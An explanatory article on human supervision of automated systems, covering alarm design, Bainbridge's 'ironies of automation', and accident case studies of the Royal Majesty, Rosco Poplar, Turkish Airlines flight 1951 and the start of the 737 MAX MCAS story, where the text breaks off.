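# Human supervision of automated systems and how operators learn that a condition the automation relies on has failed

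## What a supervisor of automation needs to know

People who supervise automated systems look after machines that mostly run themselves. Examples include a pilot using autopilot, an operator in a refinery control room, a nurse with a ward full of patient monitors, and a driver using cruise control. The machine handles the routine, and the person is there largely for when something goes wrong. The trouble often starts outside the machine's program, when a sensor ices over, a power supply drops out, data stop arriving, or someone enters a wrong setting. Many systems keep running after such a failure, and their output can look normal for a while. The supervisor has to find out in time, and in most cases can find out only from the machine.

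### Supervisory control

Engineers use the term "supervisory control" when a machine does a task and a person sets goals, watches and steps in. The term comes from an analogy with managing staff, according to *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a report on a workshop of nine specialists for the US National Research Council. A manager gives staff general directions, and they turn these into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

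Supervision has a strict sense and a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop by measuring the process through its own sensors, acting on it, measuring the result and correcting. The person sets the starting conditions and makes occasional adjustments. In the broad sense, the computer may only condense data into a display, or expand a short command into detailed actions without immediate feedback. The supervisor may be unable to tell which of these the computer is doing, because the supervisor "always sees and acts through the computer".

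Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example of supervising automation is an elevator operator who notices a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reverses the closing doors. The elevator operator can see the passenger, but an operator in a nuclear power station cannot see the water in the reactor and relies on instruments for its level and temperature, so a failed instrument can mislead the operator about the state of the reactor. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's December 2025 study *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, digital technology extends the "distance" between staff and the physical plant, since more sensing, processing and software now lie between the two. Staff must be able to detect failing sensors and switch to backup systems. How much failed sensors mislead staff in a working control room remains uncertain,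 because most of the findings come from college students doing simplified tasks.

Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary and learning from the result. The supervisor normally learns of a failure while monitoring, and has no reason to intervene until then. They also point out that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, whatever its real reliability. An operator who distrusts a good system wastes time checking its low-level functions, and past some point prefers to do the job by hand. The opposite mistake, trusting a system that is no longer reliable, led to most of the accidents in the following sections.

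### Dependencies, and what there is to learn about one

A dependency is a condition that must hold for the automation to work as intended. For example, adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed, but also uses radar to detect the vehicle ahead and slows the car when needed to keep a gap. It therefore depends on the radar having a clear view. Mud, snow or heavy rain can block that view while the engine, steering and dashboard continue to work as before.

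According to an owner's manual from Mopar, the parts and service brand for Ram and Jeep vehicles, a chime then sounds, the display shows "ACC/FCW Unavailable Wipe Front Radar Sensor", and adaptive cruise control (ACC) switches off. FCW stands for forward collision warning. The driver can still use fixed-speed cruise control.

The driver has three things to learn from this: that the radar is blocked, that adaptive cruise control has turned off, and that the car will no longer keep its distance or warn of a collision. A driver can easily take in one and miss another. For example, a driver who understands that the radar needs a wipe, and who switches to fixed-speed cruise in the meantime, may still half expect the car to slow down behind a truck. Adaptive cruise control can also be off when the radar is clear, because Mopar's system stays off after the snow has gone until the driver reactivates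 it.

Carmakers differ in how much of this they show the driver. According to Volvo's *Adaptive cruise control*, a manual page on fault tracing, the panel shows "Radar blocked See manual", which identifies only the failed condition. The driver has to read the manual to learn that the distance alert and automatic braking have also stopped working. Land Rover first tells the driver to act, with an audible alarm and a brief "DRIVER INTERVENE", and then displays a message that something is blocking the radar.

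In these cars, the mode simply changes from on to off. Other systems switch by themselves to a less capable fallback mode that can look much like the normal one. Sarter and Woods argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that flexible automation gives the supervisor the extra work of tracking which mode the machine is in and what it is doing in that mode, and that designers create new problems when they add modes without supporting that work.

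Psychologists use the term situation awareness for a person's perception and understanding of the relevant state of their surroundings, which for a supervisor includes the state of the machine. Situation awareness is necessary for oversight but not sufficient. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts a list from Sterz and colleagues of what an effective overseer needs: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a risk and reduce it, control over their own conduct (which a drunk or exhausted person lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. Of these, a hidden failure takes away the knowledge, which the paper calls "epistemic access".

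### Indicators, alarms and interlocks

Designers have three main ways to deal with a lost dependency. The differences between them lie in who has to act, and how quickly.

An indicator, such as a fuel gauge, displays a state and works only if the operator looks at it. It suits conditions that change slowly or that people check routinely.

Process plants formally define an alarm as an audible or visible signal that alerts the operator to a malfunction, deviation or other abnormal condition requiring a timely response. *Alarm Management*, the consultancy exida's guide to the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, explains each part of this definition. The definition excludes messages to maintenance technicians, lights that show a pump is idle during normal operation, and limits that only add a line to a log.

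A system can signal a condition with an alarm at first and later with only an indicator, even though the condition persists. According to *Smart Cruise Control disabled*, a page of a Kia owner's manual, the blocked-radar message and warning light turn off after a certain period. The driver can then check the cruise control's status by opening a particular view on the instrument cluster, but a driver who missed the message has to think to do so.

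An interlock automatically blocks or stops an action when a condition is not met. NIOSH's *Guidelines for Application and Use of Interlock Safety Devices* (1981), a report for the US government's occupational safety institute, defines it as a device that keeps a system safe "without operator intervention". The most familiar interlocks are on factory machines. BSI's *Safety of machinery. Interlocking devices associated with guards* (2025), a British edition of an international standard, covers devices that prevent the dangerous parts of a machine from operating, usually while its guard is open.

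Which of these a system needs depends a good deal on how much time there is to respond. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) considered this question for industrial plants. If the process can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a person can shut it down. With less time, an operator may be able to "buy time" with a response practiced repeatedly on a realistic simulator. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, she argued, the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever the cost. If engineers cannot achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded that the plant should not be built.

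A foundry accident in the NIOSH report shows why the choice matters. Molten metal from a cupola, a furnace for melting iron, fell onto wet sand and erupted, burning three workers. The cupola had an alarm, but the foreman had not sounded it. The workers sued the manufacturer, arguing that an interlock should have kept the furnace doors shut until the alarm had sounded. A jury agreed, and an appeal court upheld the verdict.

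Interlocks depend on parts that can break or be removed, though, and in two factories someone was still relying on the protection after it was gone. NIOSH also describes a press that was supposed to move only while the operator held down two buttons, one for each hand. In October 1967 it came down with a man's left hand under the ram, because the casing of the left-hand switch had broken. The man had either not noticed the fault or ignored it. At another company a manager had the safety doors taken off a bottle-trimming machine so that workers could clear jams more easily, and the machine later started up with a woman's hand inside.

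### The four outcomes of an alarm

An alarm is itself a judgment about the world, which can be wrong in two ways and right in two.

| | Something is blocking the radar | The radar is clear |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm sounds** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No alarm** | Miss | Correct silence |

The car manuals give examples of both false alarms and misses. Mopar says its warning message can, in rare cases, appear when the radar is not tracking anything, and Land Rover tells drivers to expect the same on open roads with few objects around. Kia cautions that its cruise control may work badly even when no warning appears, which is a miss.

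The false alarms on empty roads probably occur because a clean radar with no traffic ahead gets no useful echoes from traffic, just like a covered one. Suppose the alarm sounds after a set time without an echo, and that of every 100 stretches of empty road, 20 last longer than thirty seconds and two last longer than two minutes (the numbers are invented). A thirty-second limit gives the driver 20 false alarms and a two-minute limit gives only two, but with the longer limit, a driver whose radar is under snow gets no warning for two minutes and may come up behind a slow truck in that time.

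Setting an alarm's threshold involves a tradeoff between missed failures and false alarms. Suppose an alarm sounds when the strength of the evidence for a failure, *x*, is above a threshold, *t*. The miss rate is the probability that *x* ≤ *t* when something has failed, and the false alarm rate is the probability that *x* > *t* when nothing has. Raising *t* can reduce false alarms but can also increase misses, and lowering *t* can do the reverse. If a healthy system sometimes produces evidence as strong as a failed one does, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. To reduce both, a designer needs better evidence, for example from a second sensor of a different type.

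Where to put the threshold depends on how much harm each error does and how often failures happen. When failures are rare, even a good system's alarms can be mostly false. The operator can tell whether the alarm has sounded (the table's rows) but can't directly see whether the condition has failed (its columns), and so can't distinguish a hit from a false alarm, or a miss from correct silence, without another source of information. A failure that gives no signal is called a silent failure. Mopar advises drivers to use the driving conditions as a check and have a dealer realign the radar if the message keeps coming back when it is clean and dry.

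### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's paper is the classic account of why having a person watch for failures that alarms miss is a weak safeguard. The paper is five pages long and mostly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge draws together other people's studies and does not report a new experiment.

She begins with the designer, who may regard operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, which in practice are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

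An operator who takes over from automation needs skill at the controls, which fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. Lack of practice also makes faults harder to recognize, because when the process responds oddly, the operator cannot easily tell whether something has broken or the last adjustment was clumsy.

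Operators also need knowledge to take over. People recall best what they use often, and operators learn much of what they know about a plant only by running it. When they take over, they need a sense of what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge observed that operators on manual plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the process. An operator who must suddenly take over after a failure has had no time to do this and must act on very little information. Yet takeovers usually happen in unusual conditions, which require a more skilled and less burdened operator than normal running does. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the most spending on training.

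The studies she gathered gave a mixed picture of automation. In one pair of results, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. Her complaint was about how the work that automation leaves to people affects them. Researchers now make the same complaint about AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task with little human involvement. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of such agents wears down the abilities needed to oversee them, though they describe the evidence as still emerging.

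Bainbridge argues that people are also bad at monitoring. Laboratory studies going back to Mackworth in 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention to a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore need automatic alarms to detect rare faults, which led her to ask who notices when the alarm system is not working properly. The operator is unlikely to, because people stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. Later writers call this automation complacency. Making operators keep a written log does not prevent it, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

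The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and considers more factors at once, so an operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable.

Automatic control can "camouflage" a failure, in Bainbridge's word, by compensating for it, so the results may look acceptable for too long. If a tank leaks, for example, a controller can keep the level steady by opening a valve a little further each hour. The operator sees a steady level until the valve is fully open and the level starts to fall. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual movements of this kind as well as for readings out of range. She also argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously", and rejected the idea that computers should imitate the gradual decline of human performance, because a gradual decline is hard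 for a monitor to spot.

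## The Royal Majesty, 1995: a ship steered by a lost satellite signal

On the evening of June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Its officers believed the ship was in a deep-water shipping lane about 17 nautical miles farther east. Visibility was good, the sea was calm, and the engines, steering and radar worked. The trouble had begun the day before, when a cable came loose on the roof of the bridge. The grounding injured nobody, and five tugs pulled the ship free the next day, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

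### A position without satellites

The ship left St. George's, Bermuda, at noon on June 9 for a voyage to Boston of about 41 hours. Its autopilot steered by GPS. Half an hour after departure, the navigator compared the GPS position with one from Loran-C, an older system that uses radio stations on land, and the two were within about a mile of each other. At 12:52 the GPS signal failed. It returned briefly at 13:09 but was permanently lost by 13:12. The antenna cable had pulled out of its connector. The cable lay unprotected on the roof, where crew members sometimes walked, and someone had painted over it at least twice, but the NTSB could not establish what pulled it loose.

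The receiver automatically switched to dead reckoning, a fallback mode that estimated the ship's position from its last satellite position, speed and compass heading. Raytheon had designed the receiver in the 1980s, when the satellite network was incomplete and a way to bridge gaps in the signal was useful. But dead reckoning doesn't account for wind or current pushing a ship sideways. The autopilot normally corrected for this drift by steering the ship back to the planned track when its GPS position strayed. Now the position from the receiver didn't show the drift, so the autopilot didn't correct for it.

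The ship drifted off course slowly, by 17 miles in about 33.5 hours, or half a knot (a knot is one nautical mile per hour). It was travelling at roughly 14 to 19 knots, so its path was only about two degrees off the planned one. The NTSB estimated that the east-northeasterly wind could have produced a current of 0.32 knots, which over that time would account for nearly 11 of the 17 miles. The wind pushing on the ship's tall sides would account for the other six or so.

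The receiver did mark its data as invalid, with a status code in the messages it sent to the autopilot. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to read that code. Its engineers expected a GPS receiver that lost its satellite signal to send blank positions, stop transmitting or repeat the same position. Raytheon's receiver instead kept sending new, plausible positions. It also continued to identify itself as a GPS device, partly because the industry's data standard had no code for a receiver in dead reckoning mode.

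The fallback mode therefore made the failure harder to detect. In tests after the accident, a receiver without satellite, speed or heading data kept repeating its last position, which would have set off an alarm on the autopilot. The cruise line had configured the receiver to fall back on dead reckoning. STN Atlas said that during construction it had been told only that Loran-C would back up the GPS.

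### The receiver's own signals

When the receiver changed mode, it gave a one-second series of chirps like a wristwatch alarm. Since the signal failed, returned and failed again, the receiver probably chirped at least twice. It was in the chart room behind the main console, so an officer at the controls was unlikely to hear it. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, a reconstruction of the voyage from the crew's point of view, add that the bridge was busy with the departure and dropping off the harbor pilot. The pilot had left by about 12:30, though, so the receiver's distance and the brevity of its alarm probably mattered more. The receiver also had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

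After the chirps, the only remaining sign of the lost signal was on the receiver's screen, which was about the size of a playing card. It showed "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL", which meant that the receiver had no valid satellite solution. The latitude and longitude beside these letters looked the same as before. According to Lützhöft and Dekker, the letters were about one-sixth the size of the position digits.

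Officers went to this screen every hour to copy the position onto a paper chart. All of them testified that they had not seen the letters, although they knew what they meant. They noticed the letters right after the grounding. Their testimony fits Bainbridge's warning that people can copy down numbers without taking them in. The officers had seen the letters many times before, during brief losses of signal, and the NTSB thought they might have learned to pay them little attention.

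### Checks that repeated the error

To detect bad position data, the autopilot compared the GPS position with its own dead reckoning estimate. If the two differed by more than 200 meters, a loud position-fix alarm sounded.

The ship's true position is *p* + *s* + *d*, where *p* is the last agreed position, *s* is the movement since then calculated from speed and heading, and *d* is drift. A working GPS receiver gives the true position and the autopilot estimates *p* + *s*, so the two differ by *d*. Because *d* is small over the short time between updates, a gap of 200 meters probably means that the GPS position has jumped. But after the cable parted, the receiver also calculated *p* + *s*, using the same compass and speed log as the autopilot, so the difference stayed close to zero however far the ship drifted.

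A second alarm, also set to 200 meters, compared the GPS position with the planned track. It stayed silent too, because the autopilot was keeping the false position on the track.

The officers had reason to trust the position-fix alarm. In earlier months the ship's superstructure had sometimes blocked the satellites for a few minutes, which made the position and the radar map jump about and usually set off the alarm. The crew called this "chopping" and came to believe that GPS was unreliable only when it happened. In February 1995 the company moved the antenna to reduce chopping. Lützhöft and Dekker argue that trust in the system then grew, while the alarm that the crew used as a safeguard did not cover a clean, lasting loss of signal. The officers relied on this backup alarm and stopped checking the primary source, the receiver's screen, a habit the NTSB called "primary/backup inversion."

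The human checks had the same flaw. The captain required officers to plot positions by hand, but they took those positions from the GPS receiver. The map on the radar screen also used GPS, so when the captain came to the bridge and compared it with the chart, the two agreed. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that his visits may also have reassured the officers, who saw him check the ship's progress and change nothing.

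### Evidence from outside the GPS

Loran-C was working and gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. The autopilot could receive Loran-C data, but it used only one source at a time and could not compare Loran-C with GPS, so the officers had to do that themselves. The second officer said he did not, because he regarded Loran-C as a backup. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 17:00 and 18:00 on June 10, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. This is hard to believe, because if the error had grown at a steady half a knot, the ship would by then have been about 14 miles to the west of the GPS position. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

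Lützhöft and Dekker object that comparing two sets of coordinates without plotting them takes real mental effort. That may excuse missing a small error early on. But by the end the error was 17 miles, which at that latitude is more than 20 minutes of longitude. An officer looking for a discrepancy would have seen it in the coordinates.

The echo sounder, which measures the depth of water, could also have exposed the error. Officers normally set its alarm to sound when less than 3 meters of water lay beneath the keel. They set it to zero in port to stop it from sounding continuously, and on this voyage nobody had changed it back. The alarm therefore stayed silent as the ship crossed several shallow areas before it grounded. The NTSB found that the usual setting might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning.

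The first buoy marking the shipping lane, called BA, was due early in the evening. At 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar echo about where and when he expected BA, but glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye. The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles from BA. He told the master that the ship had passed BA and did not mention that he had identified it only by radar.

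The second officer took over at 20:00 and never saw the next buoy, BB. When the master telephoned at about 21:45 to ask about it, the second officer said he had seen it, and repeated this when the master came to the bridge. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. Lookouts had meanwhile reported a yellow light and several high red lights, which turned out to be on Nantucket. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing else. He had the radar on a 6-mile range, but the 12-mile range would have shown the island.

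The crews of two fishing boats had also noticed that the cruise ship was badly out of place. At about 20:42 they were discussing it in Portuguese, and they tried to call the ship in English by radio. They did not know its name and conveyed no urgency. One of them gave the ship's position, but an officer who believed his own map would have assumed the call was for another ship.

A few minutes after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, a sign of shallows. At 22:20 the ship swerved. The master ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar, saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away and ordered hard right rudder. The ship grounded at 22:25, before the helmsman could respond.

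### The dispute over blame

The NTSB named four elements of the probable cause: the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's failure to train them, deficiencies in the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. It severely criticized the watchkeeping, concluding that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display".

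Lützhöft and Dekker see a contradiction in the NTSB's reasoning. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor reliable automation poorly, then faults the officers for doing so. It says they should not have relied solely on an alarm, but accepts that they probably did not know the alarm's limits. Lützhöft and Dekker distinguish between information that was available and information a person could observe. The letters "DR" were available for 33 hours, but officers checked the screen for a position and found one. Even an officer who saw the letters would have had to work out what they meant for the autopilot and the ship.

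Schager goes further and overstates the case in *When Technology Leads Us Astray* (2007), writing that the report placed total responsibility on the mariners and did not investigate the technology or the people behind it. The NTSB tested the receiver, traced the mismatch between the two manufacturers, and concluded that STN Atlas should have programmed its autopilot to read the status code.

Criticism of the design is strongest for the ocean crossing, when the bridge's main displays showed no sign of trouble and there was nothing outside to see. Training had not made up for this. The ship's owner had not bought the manufacturer's courses, and the second officer had learned the system in three weeks on the job. In a circular, the company told officers to check the position at least every 30 minutes, but it did not specify how or require a second source.

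It is weaker for the last two hours. The ship's written procedures told officers to call the master if a navigation mark did not appear on time. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that the second officer may have taken reporting the buoy to mean reporting that the ship had reached the buoy's position. This is plausible, and it would make his report an honest mistake. But the master was asking about the buoys to get evidence from outside the ship, and the second officer gave him the GPS position as if it were a sighting.

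Husemann, Ladkin and colleagues (2003), in *A WBA of the Royal Majesty Accident*, mapped the causes without ranking them. Their method links two events only if the later one would not have happened without the earlier one. Their graph traces the failure to catch the error to the crew's checks, the depth alarm's setting and the bridge system's own error correction. It traces the position-fix alarm's silence to the compass and speed inputs that both position estimates shared. The graph shows that the crew's mistakes and the design faults were both necessary for the accident, but it cannot settle how much blame each party deserves.

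### The recommendations and what came of them

The NTSB's proposals for bridge design were mostly about independence and audibility. In a letter to the US Coast Guard, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), it asked for international standards that would require:

- several independent position receivers
- a clear signal to the crew when position data became invalid
- a clear signal when receivers disagreed significantly
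- a systematic study of how each component could fail and what would follow, repeated if the final installation differed from the design.

The Coast Guard was to submit these proposals to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The NTSB also wanted Raytheon to build receivers whose alarms sound until someone silences them, and asked the bodies that set the data standards to add an explicit code for dead reckoning.

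The NTSB issued urgent warnings in August 1995, and the Coast Guard, shipping associations and STN Atlas passed them on to operators. STN Atlas also took steps to adopt a fuller version of the data standard and to keep receivers capable of dead reckoning out of its integrated systems. By 1997 the IMO was reviewing a draft performance standard for integrated bridges. But a near-grounding in Australia 27 years after the Royal Majesty grounding showed that a ship could still meet the IMO's requirements with a single GPS receiver feeding every display.

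### The Rosco Poplar, 2022

The Rosco Poplar, a 225-meter bulk carrier built in 2008, was passing through the Great Barrier Reef before dawn on May 4, 2022, with a local pilot giving the steering orders. Its three GPS receivers fed a three-way switch that passed only one receiver's signal to both electronic charts, both radars and the transmitter that broadcast the ship's position. A unit further along the line had two input ports, but an installer had split the same signal to feed both. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that this arrangement complied with IMO standards but was "inherently vulnerable" to the failure of one receiver.

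Between 02:18 and 02:35 the selected receiver began to give wrong positions, probably because of a fault in its antenna. Unlike the Royal Majesty's receiver, which had marked its positions as invalid, this one kept sending an accuracy value within acceptable limits, so no alarm sounded. The error grew from 1,000 meters at 02:52 to 1,704 meters by 03:11, a rate of about 1.2 knots, more than twice that of the Royal Majesty's drift.

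The pilot had made 1,684 trips through this passage and carried his own navigation unit with a built-in GPS receiver. He had plugged the unit into the ship's position transmitter, and it displayed the ship's false position, which he thought was an independent one. The unit's software could sound an alarm when the built-in receiver and the ship's transmitter differed by more than 100 meters, if the user enabled it. At 03:01 the second mate cross-checked the ship's position using the range and bearing of a lighthouse. He took both from the electronic chart, which calculated them from the faulty GPS position, and they put the ship on its planned track. The traffic service on shore also relied on the position the ship broadcast and had no radar covering that area.

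The radar and the lights outside showed otherwise. By 02:35 the radar echo of another ship, the Camellia Island, had separated from the symbol marking its broadcast position. From about 02:56 the Rosco Poplar was in the red sector of a navigation light, which shows white over safe water and red over danger. The master noticed a flashing light move until it was almost dead ahead. He did not know the area, assumed the light was not the beacon on Bond Reef, and did not ask the pilot.

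At 03:11 the pilot noticed the red light and ordered a turn. About a minute later the receiver lost its position altogether and alarms sounded. When the position returned, it had jumped 1,704 meters and was now correct. The ship passed less than 200 meters from Bond Reef, which ships normally clear by about 1,500 meters. An alert also appeared on shore, but the operator mistook the jump for a software error, and 23 minutes passed before he made contact with the ship.

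The ATSB, like the NTSB, attributed much of the accident to human error. It found that the pilot and crew had relied solely on GPS, kept a poor lookout and hardly spoken to each other about the ship's progress. Technicians later rewired the bridge so that different displays could use different receivers. That would probably have exposed this fault, since one display would have shown a different position from the rest.

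It would be a weaker defense against jamming, in which a transmitter drowns out the satellite signals, or spoofing, in which it imitates them. A jammer or spoofer in range would probably affect all of a ship's GPS receivers at once, and spoofed receivers might all show the same wrong position. Radar ranges to a reef beacon and the colors of a sector light do not depend on satellites, and on the Rosco Poplar both were correct throughout. The receiver's manufacturer raised jamming and spoofing as possible sources of interference in older units, but the ATSB thought them unlikely here because no other ship in the area had reported an error.

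## Two Boeing 737 designs that relied on one sensor

Airliners carry two or more of most important sensors so that the crew can manage if one fails. But in two generations of the Boeing 737, an automatic system acted on one sensor's readings without comparing them with the other's. A false height reading led to a crash near Amsterdam in 2009 that killed nine people. False readings from a different kind of sensor led to crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 that killed all 346 people on the two aircraft. In each case, the matching sensor on the other side of the aircraft was working.

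### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

A Boeing 737-800 has two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing the echo of a radio signal. It also has two autopilots, which steer, and one autothrottle, which moves the levers that control engine thrust. Each autopilot uses the altimeter on its own side. The autothrottle uses the left altimeter and switches to the right altimeter only if the left one marks its data as unusable.

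On February 25, 2009, the first officer, who was still training on the airline's routes, was flying from Istanbul to Amsterdam in the right-hand seat, with the right autopilot on. The captain, on the left, was also his instructor, and a third pilot sat behind them as a safety observer. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the left altimeter had been giving wrong readings since shortly after takeoff. During the approach it read -8 feet, an impossible height for an aircraft in flight. The autothrottle kept using the reading because it was within the altimeter's design range and the altimeter marked it as valid.

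Just before touchdown in an automatic landing, the autothrottle enters a mode called "retard flare" that pulls the thrust levers back to idle and holds them there. The mode requires a radio height below 27 feet and flaps (surfaces that extend from the wing for slow flight) at more than 12.5 degrees, among other conditions. Flight 1951 was at 2,000 feet when the crew began the final descent, but the autothrottle was using an incorrect radio height, so all the conditions were met and it cut the power. The right autopilot had the correct height and kept flying toward the runway, raising the nose to stay on the descent path as the aircraft slowed.

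| Time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 10:24:23 | 2,000 | 168 | Descent begins, thrust goes to idle |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 | 169 | Aircraft joins the descent path |
| 10:25:10 | 900 | 158 | Crew selects landing flaps |
| 10:25:23 | 750 | 144 | Speed drops through the selected landing speed |
| 10:25:47 | 460 | 107 | Stall warning |

The crew expected idle thrust at first, because air traffic control had turned the aircraft toward the runway so late that it was above the descent path and had to lose height and speed together. The engines should have powered up again when the speed reached 144 knots, but they did not. The stick shaker went off 24 seconds later, vibrating the control columns to warn that the wings were close to a stall, in which they lose most of their lift.

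The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward but was probably interrupted when the captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. One of the pilots then switched off the autothrottle, but nine seconds passed between the stall warning and full thrust. By then the aircraft had stalled about 350 feet above the ground. It hit a field 1.5 kilometers short of the runway, and the dead included all three pilots.

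### What the displays showed

The captain's display showed -8 feet and the first officer's showed the correct height, but there was no alert for the difference. The 737 had such an alert only for its barometric altimeters, which measure height from air pressure. The display replaces the height with the letters "RA" only when a radio altimeter detects its own failure.

The crew did see and hear symptoms of the failure. The horn that warns of landing with the wheels up sounded several times during the descent, once when the aircraft was above 8,000 feet. The captain remarked "radio altimeter", and the safety pilot mentioned a radio altimeter failure about a minute and a half before the crash. Guidance bars disappeared from the captain's display. When the crew armed the speed brakes, which are wing panels that help the aircraft stop, a green light for normal operation and an amber light for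 a fault both came on.

None of these signals concerned the autothrottle. Sidney Dekker studied the crew's behavior separately for the Dutch Safety Board. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, Dekker (2009) observed that the altimeter's failure had shown up as false alerts from other systems. The horn also stopped for good once the wheels were down, which would have suggested that whatever was wrong no longer mattered.

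The one direct sign of the autothrottle's state was the word "RETARD" at the top of both main displays. In that phase of flight, the displays would normally have read "MCP SPD", meaning that the autothrottle was holding the selected speed. The 737 used "RETARD" for two modes, so a pilot who read the word could not tell which one was on. After the mode for ordinary descents, the autothrottle goes back to protecting the aircraft from flying too slowly, but the landing mode gives no such protection.

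The crew's displays also showed the speed, and at 126 knots the frame around it changed color and began to flash. The crew was busy with the landing checklist. Dekker argues that they had to notice that something had not happened, since the aircraft was still slowing down as they had wanted it to a few seconds earlier. The Board gave more weight to an airline rule that the crew did not follow, which requires crews to break off an approach in poor visibility if they have not finished preparing to land by 1,000 feet.

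After the crash, the Board learned of four similar incidents. In all of them the crews turned off the autothrottle and landed safely, so pilots could notice the fault. But those aircraft were already settled on the descent path, where a drop to idle thrust is abnormal and probably easier to notice.

### What the manuals left out

Flying on the right autopilot seemed a sensible option for a crew with a faulty left altimeter. The pilots' manuals implied that the right-hand computer would then be in control, using data from the right altimeter. No manual or training document for pilots mentioned that the autothrottle would still depend on the left altimeter. The Dutch Safety Board called this arrangement a relic of the original 737, which gave priority to the captain's side.

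Dekker suggests that the crew believed they had protected the automation from the faulty altimeter by using the right-hand autopilot. This is possible, but nothing in the cockpit recording shows that they chose it for that reason. Turkish Airlines used the right-hand autopilot whenever the first officer was flying, and this crew also tried to engage the left-hand one. The gap in the manuals matters either way, because even a crew that had correctly diagnosed the altimeter fault would have had no reason to suspect the autothrottle.

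Boeing had published a related warning in 2004, in a guide that airlines consult before a flight if something on the aircraft is broken. It told them not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for landing if a radio altimeter was out of action. After the crash the Board asked whether this should also apply to failures in flight. Boeing said no, for three reasons:

- A checklist has to start from a failure that pilots can readily identify, and this one produced no alert.
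- The right response differed between aircraft, in ways that pilots could not see.
- Turning off working systems would deprive the crew of equipment meant to serve as a backup.

The first reason is true of checklists, but it leaves pilots without a procedure for a failure that triggers no alert. The Board accepted that a checklist might be the wrong place to inform pilots, but said Boeing should have done so in a bulletin in 2004.

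Boeing's safety review board had considered the problem that year, looking at two flights on which the autothrottle had gone into landing mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It decided that this was not a safety problem, because pilots had enough warnings to recover and the fault was unlikely to occur below 500 feet.

Later reports gave Boeing little reason to reconsider, because pilots rarely reported a fault that raised no alert. In 2008 Boeing received 15 reports of false radio heights that had affected automatic flight, two of them involving the landing mode. It later estimated that 456 cases of a false height without a failure warning had occurred that year. On the aircraft that crashed, recorded data showed 148 false heights in 1,143 flights, only a few of which pilots had reported. In the two days before the crash, the aircraft's autothrottle had gone into landing mode too early on two flights.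 Neither crew reported this. According to Dekker, one of the pilots decided not to because no warning flag had ever appeared.

From 2006, Boeing delivered new 737s with software that blocked the landing mode if the two altimeters differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, could not run the software, and no regulator made it mandatory for the rest. Tests for the Board also showed that it did not always work.

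The Board did not publish Dekker's study for more than a decade. The New York Times' *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing* says the Board did so a day after the newspaper detailed the findings, and accuses it of leaving out or playing down the main findings. That is only partly fair, because the Board's own report does say that pilots had no way to learn that the autothrottle relied on one sensor. But by the time Dekker's study came out, two newer 737s had crashed after another automatic system relied on one sensor.

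### MCAS

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. Its engines are larger than those of the previous generation, the 737 NG, and sit higher and farther forward. In some unusual conditions, such as an approaching stall, they make the control column lighter to pull than US rules allow. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains in its review of the aircraft that MCAS pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail (FAA, 2020).

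MCAS works only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack is high. Angle of attack is the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. A small vane on each side of the nose measures it, but the original MCAS used the reading from only one. If that vane read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight.

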